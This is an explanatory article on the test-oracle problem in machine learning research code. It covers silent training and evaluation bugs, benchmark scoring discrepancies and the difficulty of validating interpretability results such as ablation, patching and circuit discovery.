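# Checking machine learning research code and metrics when the right answer is unknown, with interpretability as the hard case

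## What it means to check code when the right answer is unknown

Programmers usually check a program by running it on an input whose correct output they already know. Researchers often can't check their code this way, because they write it to find out something nobody knows. This problem affects much of machine learning. It is worst in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, where researchers often don't know even roughly what number to expect.

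Suppose a researcher is studying how a language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, finishes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The researcher suspects that one attention head, a small component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, helps the model choose "Mary", and writes a script that disables the head on a hundred such sentences. With the head working, the model scores "Mary" 3.0 points above "John" on average. With the head disabled, the gap is 1.2 points. The script computes (3.0 − 1.2) / 3.0 and reports that the head explains 60% of the behaviour. These figures are invented, but the procedure is ordinary. A script with a mistake would also print a percentage, and the researcher has no earlier measurement or theoretical prediction to check it against.

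### Test oracles and the oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of determining whether a program's output is correct for a given input. It may be a formal specification, a list of expected outputs, an older version of the program, or a person who knows the field well enough to judge the result. In their 2015 survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's 1978 work. The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a program when no oracle exists or when consulting one takes too much work. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes the second case as one where a person can check an output only by redoing the program's work.

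Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if an oracle is possible in theory but working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Barr and colleagues quote her description of one such kind: "Programs which were written in order to determine the answer in the first place." This kind includes the 60% script and most other research code. The term "non-testable" is a little misleading, since a tester can still catch some outputs that cannot be right.

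Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects what a program does, though it may give no verdict on some inputs. Ground truth is an oracle that always gives the right verdict, which they say nobody can have in all but the most trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Suppose the researcher adds a check that rejects any percentage below 0 or above 100. The check is unsound, because it accepts 60% when the true figure is 35%. It is also incomplete. If disabling the head put "John" ahead by 0.6 points, the correct result would be (3.0 + 0.6) / 3.0, or 120%, and the check would reject it.

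Most of the research that Barr and colleagues collected is of limited help here. Of 694 publications, 317 deal with oracles derived from formal specifications, which research code rarely has. Another 76 deal with oracles for faults that are obvious without any specification, such as crashes. These oracles by definition miss silent bugs, which are errors that produce wrong numbers without a crash or warning. Only 56 address cases where no automatic oracle is available.

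Oracles can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for AI agents, points out that every test run uses the oracle without testing it, so its faults go unnoticed. A researcher who asks a chatbot whether 60% looks plausible faces a similar problem. According to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of work that uses language models to judge program outputs, an oracle based only on the model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it.

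Whether an oracle exists sometimes depends on how the researcher sets up the experiment. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* compares two ways of making false answers for a dataset. The first applies a fixed rule to a correct answer, such as swapping a name or changing a number, so anyone can verify every item by reapplying the rule and comparing the two strings. The second has a language model write the false answer freely. No mechanical check can then separate a defective item from one that is merely short, so a bug that spoils some of the items may go unnoticed.

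### Three questions about one number

The 60% can support a claim about the model only if three things are true, and a test oracle for the script helps check just one of them.

Checking the code means checking whether the script computes the quantity its author intended. Suppose a researcher wants to disable one particular attention head and compare the model's scores for two names at the end of the sentence. If the researcher counts layers from one and the software library counts from zero, the script disables a head in the wrong layer. If the sentences differ in length and the script pads the short ones with filler, it may read the scores at a filler position. In both cases the script still prints a percentage, which may look reasonable.

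The metric question, or metric validity, is whether the intended quantity measures the property that the researcher says it measures. It comes up well outside interpretability. The practical methodology chapter of *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) uses the example of a hypothetical test for a disease that affects one person in a million. A program that always answers "healthy" is 99.9999% accurate. That figure is computed correctly but gives almost no information about whether the program can detect the disease.

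For the attention head, the problem is what "explains" means, and it arises even when the script has no bugs. If two heads do the same job and either one suffices, disabling each alone changes nothing, so the script reports 0% for both, even though disabling them together destroys the behaviour. If the job needs both heads, disabling either one destroys the behaviour, so each scores 100% and together they "explain" 200%.

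*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits, where a circuit is a subset of a network's components that is said to carry out a behaviour. Both circuits in a pair had the same size and came from the same automatic search method. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better standard score reproduced the model's answers less well. The measure of how well a circuit reproduces those answers is not ground truth either, because it also comes from running the circuit with the rest of the network disturbed. The result still shows that two sensible measures often disagree about which circuit is better, with no bug in either.

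The conclusion question is whether the claim follows from the number. Even if 60% is the right figure and measures the head's importance fairly, a hundred sentences built on one template are not enough to show that the head is how the model keeps track of who receives what. The head might matter only when a sentence contains exactly two names, and something else must account for the remaining 40%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes a similar point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction in a model's internal activity that pushes the model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

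Software engineers make a related distinction between verification and validation. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) separates the two by what a failed test means. In verification, the program has violated a property that the algorithm must have, so the code contains a fault. In validation, it has violated a property that the user expected, and the algorithm may be working correctly but not doing what the user wanted.

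Distinguishing coding errors from flaws in the metric matters because they have different remedies. A researcher who finds a wrong layer number can correct it and rerun the script, but a flaw in the metric affects every study that used it, even those with correct code. An odd-looking result isn't enough to tell which problem caused it, and a result that looks right may be affected by both.

### Partial oracles in ordinary machine learning

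Most machine learning research has no full oracle either. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville observe that if a network reaches 5% error on a new task, researchers have no straightforward way to know whether that is the error they should expect or a sign that something is wrong. They do have partial oracles, which are checks that can expose some wrong results but can't confirm a right one.

The easiest check is to watch the training loss, the measure of error that training is supposed to reduce. If it does not fall, something is wrong. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville recommend training on a tiny dataset as a sharper form of this check. If a classifier cannot learn to label even a single example correctly, the code usually has a defect.

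Accuracy on held-out data, examples that the network did not see in training, is a stronger check because the labels come from outside the program. Seca says that in machine learning the data is the oracle, but adds that the data does not always represent the problem correctly. Comparing training error with held-out error gives further clues. Low training error with high held-out error usually means that the training code works and the network has fit its training examples too closely. It can also mean that the program prepared the held-out data differently, or saved and reloaded the network incorrectly. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville say that when both errors are high, it is hard to tell whether the code has a bug or the network is too weak for the task.

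Published results supply a baseline. If other groups report 3% error with the same method and data, an error of 5% needs explaining. Reference implementations, which are versions of a method that many people have used, allow the closest comparison. Someone who rewrites a published model can load the same weights (the numbers the network learned in training) into both versions, feed them the same text and compare the outputs number by number. This is nearly a full oracle for the code question, but only for what the reference already does, and the reference may have bugs too.

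*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from the AI company Hugging Face, describes a case in which one of these checks failed and another worked. The company's engineers were training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 384 processors. For two days the logs showed nothing unusual and the loss kept falling. After about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which such models read text), the engineers compared the model with saved copies of its predecessor from the same stage of training. The new model was doing worse, although the old one had only 1.7 billion weights and was trained on a poorer mix of data.

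The engineers had already tested nearly every other difference between the two training runs, which left the code that splits the model across processors. They trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with and without splitting, and the split version did consistently worse. The cause was that every processor holding part of the model used the same random seed, the number that fixes a computer's "random" choices, so the parts started with correlated weights instead of independent ones. The team fixed the bug and restarted the run from the beginning.

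Nobody at Hugging Face knew what score the new model should have at that point, only that it should beat a smaller model trained on worse data. That was enough to reveal a problem. The bug had also been present in their earlier small-scale experiments with the 3-billion-weight model, but those results had seemed to make sense. Without saved copies of the older model to compare against, the engineers would have seen the loss falling and benchmark scores rising, and would have had little reason to stop.

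### What interpretability researchers compute

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes along the way.

Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Both add their output to a running vector, one per token, called the residual stream:

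stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Each head's output is a separate term in this sum, so it makes sense to ask what one head contributes. The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, researchers can fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights, which leaves one scaling factor on the contributions.

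A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, for instance whether the person who receives the drink is a woman. If it succeeds on held-out sentences, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Because probes have labels, researchers can use held-out accuracy as a partial oracle, as they do in ordinary machine learning.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes, as the 60% script does. The researcher has to replace that contribution with something, and Geng and colleagues distinguish three common choices: zeros, the component's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on another prompt, which they call resampling. All three give later parts of the network inputs they would not normally receive.

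Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a typical experiment takes three passes through the network. The researcher runs the original sentence and stores its activations, then runs an altered sentence, perhaps with different names, for which the model gives a different answer. In the third pass, the researcher runs the altered sentence again with one stored activation copied in. If the original answer comes back, the copied activation carried information that matters to that answer. Neither patching nor ablation involves training or labels, so the researcher has no loss or held-out accuracy to check.

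Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. To address this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild a network's activations from a large dictionary of units called latents, using only a few at a time. They hope each latent will stand for one recognisable thing, and they label it by looking at the texts that activate it. A broken training script will often show up in the SAE's training loss, which includes the error in the rebuilt activations. But a low error is weak evidence that the labels are right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that good reconstruction does not by itself explain how the network works.

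A circuit consists of parts, which may be attention heads, MLP blocks or SAE latents, and connections that show which part takes input from another. Researchers have published a circuit in a small language model for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The version Geng and colleagues tested has 963 connections and gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time on new prompts. Researchers usually test a circuit for faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the full network does. They ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the outputs, so a faithfulness score, like the 60%, depends on what they replace the ablated parts with.

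## How bugs stay hidden in machine learning code

Faulty machine learning code often keeps running and appears to work. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 training run continued for two days with a bug in it because the loss kept falling. Machine learning code does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and many mistakes don't cause a crash because the arithmetic can still be done on the wrong numbers.

### Right shape, wrong meaning

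Programs store data and weights in tensors, which are arrays with a shape. A tensor of shape 32 × 128 might hold 32 sentences of 128 tokens each. Libraries check that shapes fit together, but a shape does not record what each dimension stands for. If a layer expects tokens along the first dimension and sentences along the second, it will treat the first tokens of all 32 sentences as one sentence. The output still has a valid shape, and the network trains on it.

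*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) lists this mistake among typical silent bugs, along with layers that the program never calls. Gwardys's testing tool also found a bug in timm, a library of image models. In timm's version of the GCViT model, the prediction for one image depends on which other images are in the batch. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) quotes an interview with a developer who had loaded images with the colour channels in the first dimension instead of the last. The developer said of the program, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did."

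Square matrices are especially risky because swapping their rows and columns leaves the shape unchanged. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Amazon uses to check training code part by part. They found that when one framework loaded the language model gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of weight matrices in all 32 of the model's "experts", the parallel blocks among which the model divides its work. No shape check caught the swap. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the checks for stable training.

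Libraries such as PyTorch can combine some tensors of different shapes through broadcasting, which repeats the values of one or both tensors to make them fit. This works if each mismatched dimension has size 1 or is missing in one of the tensors. Programmers rely on it, for instance, to subtract one average from a whole column. But suppose a network predicts four house prices as a 4 × 1 column, and the program stores the true prices as a plain list of four. Subtracting one from the other should give four errors. The library treats the list as a row, expands both into 4 × 4 grids and returns 16 differences, one for every pairing of a prediction with a price. The average of their squares is still a single number, so the program can use it as the loss.

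If the true prices are 1, 2, 3 and 4, perfect predictions should have a loss of 0, but this program gives them 2.5. The lowest loss it can give is 1.25, which the network reaches by predicting the average price for every house. If the network starts by predicting 0 for every house, the researcher sees the loss fall from 7.5 towards 1.25 while the network learns to ignore its inputs.

### Training adapts around a fault

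Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss that the program computes. If a bug distorts one part of the network, the other parts adjust to compensate, and the loss still falls. The finished model performs worse than it would have without the bug, but the researcher can't see this without knowing how well it should perform.

Some bugs affect things the loss does not measure. Wen and colleagues found that one framework's training code for the model GLM-5.3-Flash omitted the end-of-reply token from the loss. The model was therefore not trained to stop, but the loss on all the other tokens fell as usual. In another case, the program stored weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Most updates were too small to change the last digit, so 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old values, yet the loss still looked normal. *TTrace*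 (2025), which describes a tool for finding such bugs, gives an example of a faulty program whose loss curve stays close to a correct program's for many steps.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the 2022 training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. The code split most layers across processors but kept a full copy of the small normalisation layers on each one, and those copies had to stay identical. The optimiser, the code that updates the weights, was supposed to limit the size of every update, but it applied the limit to the copied layers only on the first processor, so the copies drifted apart. Nothing crashed, the loss and accuracy looked normal, and the bug went unnoticed for 10 days. When Jiang and colleagues recreated the bug in a small model, merging the mismatched copies into one model raised its test loss by 2.7% after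 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

Wen and colleagues give the best evidence that a training run can look healthy and still contain bugs. In September and October 2026, they found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed every whole-run check. They first found 29 of the 32 by comparing individual parts of training with a trusted reference, and only one by watching whole runs.

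### Surveys of real faults

Humbatova and colleagues catalogued 375 deep learning faults by reading 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow and interviewing 20 researchers and practitioners. They sorted the faults into five groups: model structure, tensors and inputs, training, GPU use, and calls to the framework.

Wrong tensor shapes came up 21 times on the websites and 5 times in the interviews, while wrong labels in the training data came up once on the websites and 12 times in the interviews. A likely reason is that a wrong shape often stops the program with an error message, which the programmer can paste into a question. Wrong labels produce no such message, and the programmer may not know that anything is wrong. Counts based on public reports therefore probably understate silent bugs.

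*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) examines 77 silent bugs in Keras itself, the part of Google's TensorFlow that most users program with. The researchers selected them from 1,168 closed bug reports, keeping only silent bugs that users had reproduced and developers had fixed. Wrong calculations made up 29.9% of them, wrong parameter settings 20.8%, misleading messages 19.5%, and errors in saving or reloading a model 13%. The rest involved wrong shapes, wasted time or memory, and wrong model structure. In one of the worst cases, a user trained a model to 100% accuracy on a two-class problem, saved it, reloaded it immediately and got 50%, which is no better than guessing.

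The 77 bugs are about 7% of the reports, but the true share could be much higher, because a bug had to be noticed, reproduced and fixed to be counted. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks, where 24.3% of the bugs gave incorrect results without a crash.

Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors whose causes were known. User code caused 32% and frameworks another 32%. Mathematical operations and hardware caused 12% each, compilers caused 8%, and other factors caused the rest. In this sample, a researcher who checked only their own script would have missed about two thirds of the errors.

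### TrainCheck: learning rules from healthy runs

Jiang and colleagues argue that loss and accuracy are too noisy and too far from the cause to reveal most silent errors. Their system, TrainCheck, instead checks rules that should hold at every training step. It infers these rules from working programs, such as a software library's example programs.

TrainCheck runs the working programs and records which functions they call and how the model and optimiser change. It stores a short fingerprint of each tensor instead of all its values. It then generates candidate rules from five templates. One template requires two values to stay equal, another requires one event to happen during another (the weights must change during an optimiser step), and a third requires certain calls to occur in a fixed order. The other two constrain a function's inputs and outputs.

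Many candidate rules hold only some of the time. For each one, TrainCheck collects the cases where it held and the cases where it failed, and searches for a condition that separates them. If it finds none, it discards the rule. The rule that would have caught the BLOOM bug is that different processors hold equal weights. In the healthy run, this rule failed 38 times for every time it held, because most weights are split across processors. TrainCheck found that it held whenever the weights were copied instead of split. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck learned the rule from a run on two processors, while BLOOM trained on 384.

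Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors that they reproduced. It caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored signals such as loss and accuracy caught 2 between them, both cases in which the model had stopped learning entirely. One of the two errors TrainCheck missed ended training too early, although every step up to then was correct. The other corrupted the model's weights as they were saved. TrainCheck also helped find six bugs whose causes nobody had reported, and developers have fixed three of them.

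TrainCheck's false alarm rate on healthy programs was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs. False alarms were more troublesome in practice. In one of the six new cases, only 52 of the 100 violations it reported pointed to the real problem.

The larger limitation is that TrainCheck needs a healthy run to learn from. Gwardys points out that a researcher still writing a new architecture does not have one. Gwardys's own tool needs only a model and one batch of data, and applies 18 hand-written checks. On 191 models not used to develop it, the tool caught 78% of the bugs that Gwardys deliberately inserted. But only 3 of 28 real bugs reproduced from Stack Overflow, and 3 of 18 from TrainCheck's public collection, were of a kind that such a tool could detect.

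### The gradient accumulation bug

In October 2024, developers learned that many popular programs for training language models had been computing the loss incorrectly. The error was in gradient accumulation, which programs use when a batch is too large to fit in memory. The program splits the batch into pieces, computes the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) for each piece, and adds the gradients up before updating the model. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

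The programs averaged the loss over the tokens in each piece and then averaged those averages. This is correct only if every piece has the same number of tokens, and texts differ in length. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0:

correct loss = (10 × 1.0 + 90 × 2.0) / 100 = 1.9

average of the two averages = (1.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.5

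The error affects training as well as the reported number. Each token should have a weight of 1/100, but the faulty formula gives each token in the short piece a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long piece a weight of 1/180. A token in the short piece therefore has nine times as much influence on training as a token in the long piece.

*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the training software company Unsloth, presents a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, which means that tokens in short texts have higher losses on average. In the example above, the short piece has the lower loss, so the faulty figure is too low. A researcher therefore can't correct old results by adjusting them all in one direction.

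Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traces the fault in the company's own library to a default loss function. The function averaged the loss over the tokens it received, which was right for a whole batch, but the training code also used it on pieces of a batch. The corrected version adds up the losses and divides by the total number of tokens in all the pieces. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) adds that the same error arises when a program spreads a batch over several processors, because each processor has only its own token count.

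Anyone who writes a custom loss function can still introduce the same bug. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the function has to divide the loss by the total token count itself, or the library will divide it by the number of pieces. Keras once had a similar bug, which Tambon and colleagues include among their 77. With three examples in batches of two and one, and mean losses of 10 and 9, Keras reported an average of 9.5 instead of 9.67. The bug affected only the reported loss, not training.

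### Bugs in evaluation code

Errors in the code that scores a model can change a paper's conclusion even when the model works correctly. In 2023 a research group published a text classifier that uses gzip, a file compressor, instead of a neural network. It relies on similar texts compressing well together. To label a new text, it finds the k most similar texts in a labelled collection and picks their most common label. The group reported that this beat every other method they tried, including the neural network BERT, on five datasets unlike BERT's training data.

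The group used k = 2. As Sinai (2023) explains, this makes ties very common, because the vote is tied whenever the two neighbours have different labels. The code counted a tie as correct if either label was right, which effectively gave the classifier two guesses at each text.

Suppose that for 70 of 100 texts both neighbours have the right label, for 20 exactly one does, and for 10 neither does. The group's scoring gives 90%. Choosing between tied labels at random would get about half of the 20 right, giving about 80%. When other researchers reran nearest-neighbour classifiers of this kind with fair tie-breaking, accuracy fell by up to 9 percentage points, close to the 10-point drop in this invented example.

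The lead author replied that the scoring was deliberate. It gave an upper bound on accuracy, an appendix described it, and the paper's other nearest-neighbour methods were scored the same way. The author added that breaking ties at random would have required 425 small-sample experiments instead of 85 to get stable averages. On this account, the code did what its author intended, and the fault was in the metric. The upper bound was not comparable with the actual accuracy of BERT, which had only one guess per text.

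Two correct programs can also give different scores under the same name. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In June 2023, Hugging Face engineers compared three programs that run it: the benchmark's original code, Stanford University's HELM, and the evaluation harness of the research group EleutherAI. They tested the same models with each program, including Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-40B.

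| Program | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | The likeliest of the letters A, B, C and D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | The likeliest next token of any kind | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI harness | The likeliest full answer, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% |

The programs also worded their prompts slightly differently. The choice of program changed LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points and changed which model scored highest. None of the three ways of reading an answer is obviously wrong, so an MMLU score means little without the name of the program that produced it.

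Answer keys contain errors too, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues had people recheck 5,700 of the benchmark's questions and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and much harder test, have answers that conflict with published research.

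AI agents carry out tasks instead of answering questions, and benchmarks for them add scoring code that may have bugs. Zhu and colleagues found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service. Some of those tasks were deliberately impossible, and the scoring code accepted an empty response as a correct refusal.

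### What exposed the bugs

People found the gradient accumulation bug by comparing two numbers that should have matched. Unsloth credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with noticing the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in 2024. To reproduce it, Unsloth's developers trained on 16 texts per update, first all at once and then in smaller and smaller batches. The loss curves differed when they should have been the same.

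One popular explanation was rounding error, but the gap remained when researchers summed the gradients in a more precise number format. Unsloth's developers then located the fault by removing the division by the number of tokens, which made the curves coincide. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch* noticed the same mismatch and found the same cause.

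The Keras user whose model lost half its accuracy could compare the result with a figure from just before saving. People noticed the differences between programs that score models on MMLU because LLaMA-65B scored far lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's paper. In all these cases, the faulty number looked reasonable by itself.

BLOOM's developers were lucky to find the mismatched copies while investigating another error, before anyone had used the model. Nobody had compared the copies until then, although they were supposed to be identical and comparing them did not require knowing how well the model should perform.

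Reading the code exposed the other two bugs. Sinai credits the programmer Ken Schutte with raising the problem of ties in the gzip code, which the research group had made public. Sinai also says the code made its predictions and scored them in the same loop, which obscured the biased scoring. At Amazon, an AI coding agent found the swapped matrices in gpt-oss-20b while reading the code that loads the model, and a comparison with a reference implementation confirmed the bug.

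A simple calculation could also have exposed the swapped matrices. The model chooses among about 200,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.2, the natural logarithm of 200,000. The faulty run started at 17.08, so the supposedly trained model was doing worse than a uniform guess.

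## Why unexplored interpretability work is harder to check

Interpretability researchers seldom have a baseline as clear as the loss of a uniform guess, especially when they study a new behaviour or use a new method. Their code can have the same bugs as ordinary machine learning code, but they get fewer chances to notice them.

### The missing signals

A program that tests an image classifier can count mistakes because people have labelled the images, but nobody has a list of correct answers for what each attention head does. The weights determine everything the network computes, but a person can't understand the network by reading a billion of them. The researcher therefore wants a short description, such as "this head copies the name that appears only once". According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers also have no accepted measure of how faithful, complete or useful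 an explanation is.

Earlier results are also scarce, and figures from a similar network can mislead. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small networks trained to track whether the number of ones in a sequence so far is odd or even, all of which reached 100% accuracy. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer in each network. They copied a set's activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and counted the set as carrying the answer if the output switched to match the first input's answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest such set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Someone who found two units in one network and four in the next could not tell from the counts whether the script used on the second network had a bug.

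Researchers also don't know how large an effect to expect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons (single units in the MLP blocks) that affected its answers. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed the preference by about 0%. The activations hardly vary between questions, so zeroing them removes a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, while swapping them puts almost the same signal back.

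Suppose a researcher means to swap in activations from other questions, but a bug writes zeros instead, and the script prints 27% when the correct figure is 0%. Either figure would look reasonable in a paper, so the researcher has no reason to doubt the result and concludes that the neurons store facts about particular capitals.

Interpretability methods nearly always return something that a person can make sense of. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. Many of these methods emphasise edges because of how they do the calculation, and people find edges striking too, so the map of a cat photo may trace the cat's ears even if the network ignored them. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt warn that a vivid picture creates a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the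 network, and that a researcher looking through such pictures may see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test.

Reading texts that activate an SAE latent carries the same risk, because someone who looks for a theme in twenty of them will often find one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) documents that methods of nearly every type have produced plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Morcos and Leavitt blame much of this on vague hypotheses. If researchers don't say beforehand what result would count against their idea, hardly any output can look wrong to them.

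### When several explanations fit

Many interpretability questions are non-identifiable, meaning that several explanations fit everything the researcher has observed.

The function XOR, for example, returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give identical outputs, so the outputs can't show which one a network uses. Looking inside the network may not settle it either. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. Two researchers could reach different conclusions about this neuron without either making a mistake. One who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that it computes OR, while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes AND.

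In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit such networks. They used networks small enough to try every candidate and judged the candidates by the field's own criteria. One common strategy is to find a circuit first and then work out what it computes. In a single network trained on XOR, this gave 85 circuits that reproduced the outputs perfectly, with about 536 valid interpretations each, or roughly 45,500 in all. Another strategy, starting with a possible algorithm and looking for parts of the network that match its steps, gave 159 perfect matches. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 to about 910,000.

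Comparing the results of two programs is one of the most useful checks on code. If they compute the average of the same list and disagree, at least one has a bug. The check is weaker when the programs search the same network for a circuit, because they may disagree even when both are correct.

Yavuz found something similar in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, so the problem may not be limited to toy networks. The models answered two-step riddles, such as one about *The Lion King* in which the first step leads to Simba and the second to the answer, Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a simpler question whose answer was the riddle's first step, such as Simba. This usually made the model prefer the first-step answer to the correct one. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In one of the models, copying in the activations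 of just four neurons was enough to switch the answer to the *Lion King* riddle.

Across the three models, the full group of 12 neurons switched the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, each of two non-overlapping subsets could also switch it alone. A researcher who found one of these subsets could correctly claim that it was enough to switch the answer, but not that it was the only place to intervene. Such alternatives were more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preference after seeing some of the results.

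In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much a researcher's choices can change the conclusion. The study used one model (GPT-2 small), one task (sentences like the one about Mary and John) and one software library. Mahale varied seven choices, such as what to replace ablated parts with and which score to use, using only options found in published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many parts were involved.

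Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

Part of this disagreement came from comparing small circuits with large ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and looked only at whether the statement named early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits disagreed in 38% of pairs, so the search finds something real about the network, but it isn't reliable enough to locate a behaviour from one run.

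When two programs list different parts for a circuit, both may still be right about the computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits with different parts carried out the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Mahale checked for this in the GPT-2 circuits and found almost no correlation between what different circuits did, but tested only one small model on one task, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

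Other sciences have this problem too. In *Many hands make tight work*, Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 research teams the same data and asked them whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. It may be enough for it to correctly predict what the network will do and how it will respond to changes. That is a reasonable standard for a finished explanation, and an explanation can fail it. But a researcher can't use it to determine whether the program that produced the explanation did what they intended.

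### How much a plausible result is worth

Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, has a rule of thumb that a surprising result from your own experiment is 80% likely to be caused by a bug. The rule works only for people who can predict results well enough that a surprise is evidence of a bug.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 experiments have a bug that affects the result. Nobody knows the true rate for interpretability. Soergel (2014), in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, argues that such errors may be common in science but gives no measured rate. The nearest figure is from economics and political science, where a large replication project found coding errors in a quarter of recent studies in leading journals, though not all of them changed the results (cited in Ferman and Finamor, 2025, *There must be an error here!*).

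In a mature field, suppose correct code gives an expected result 90% of the time and buggy code does so 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule:

chance of a bug after an expected result = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 9%

In new territory, researchers have only a vague idea of what is plausible, so many wrong numbers pass. Suppose buggy code now gives a plausible result 80% of the time, while correct code still does so 90% of the time. For 100 experiments, the figures are:

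| Setting and result | Correct code | Buggy code | Chance of a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature field, expected result | 63 | 6 | 9% |
| Mature field, surprising result | 7 | 24 | 77% |
| New territory, plausible result | 63 | 24 | 28% |
| New territory, implausible result | 7 | 6 | 46% |

The 77% is close to Gao's 80%. But in unexplored work, a plausible result lowers the chance of a bug only from 30% to 28%, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the code. Even an implausible result is slightly more likely to be real than to come from a bug.

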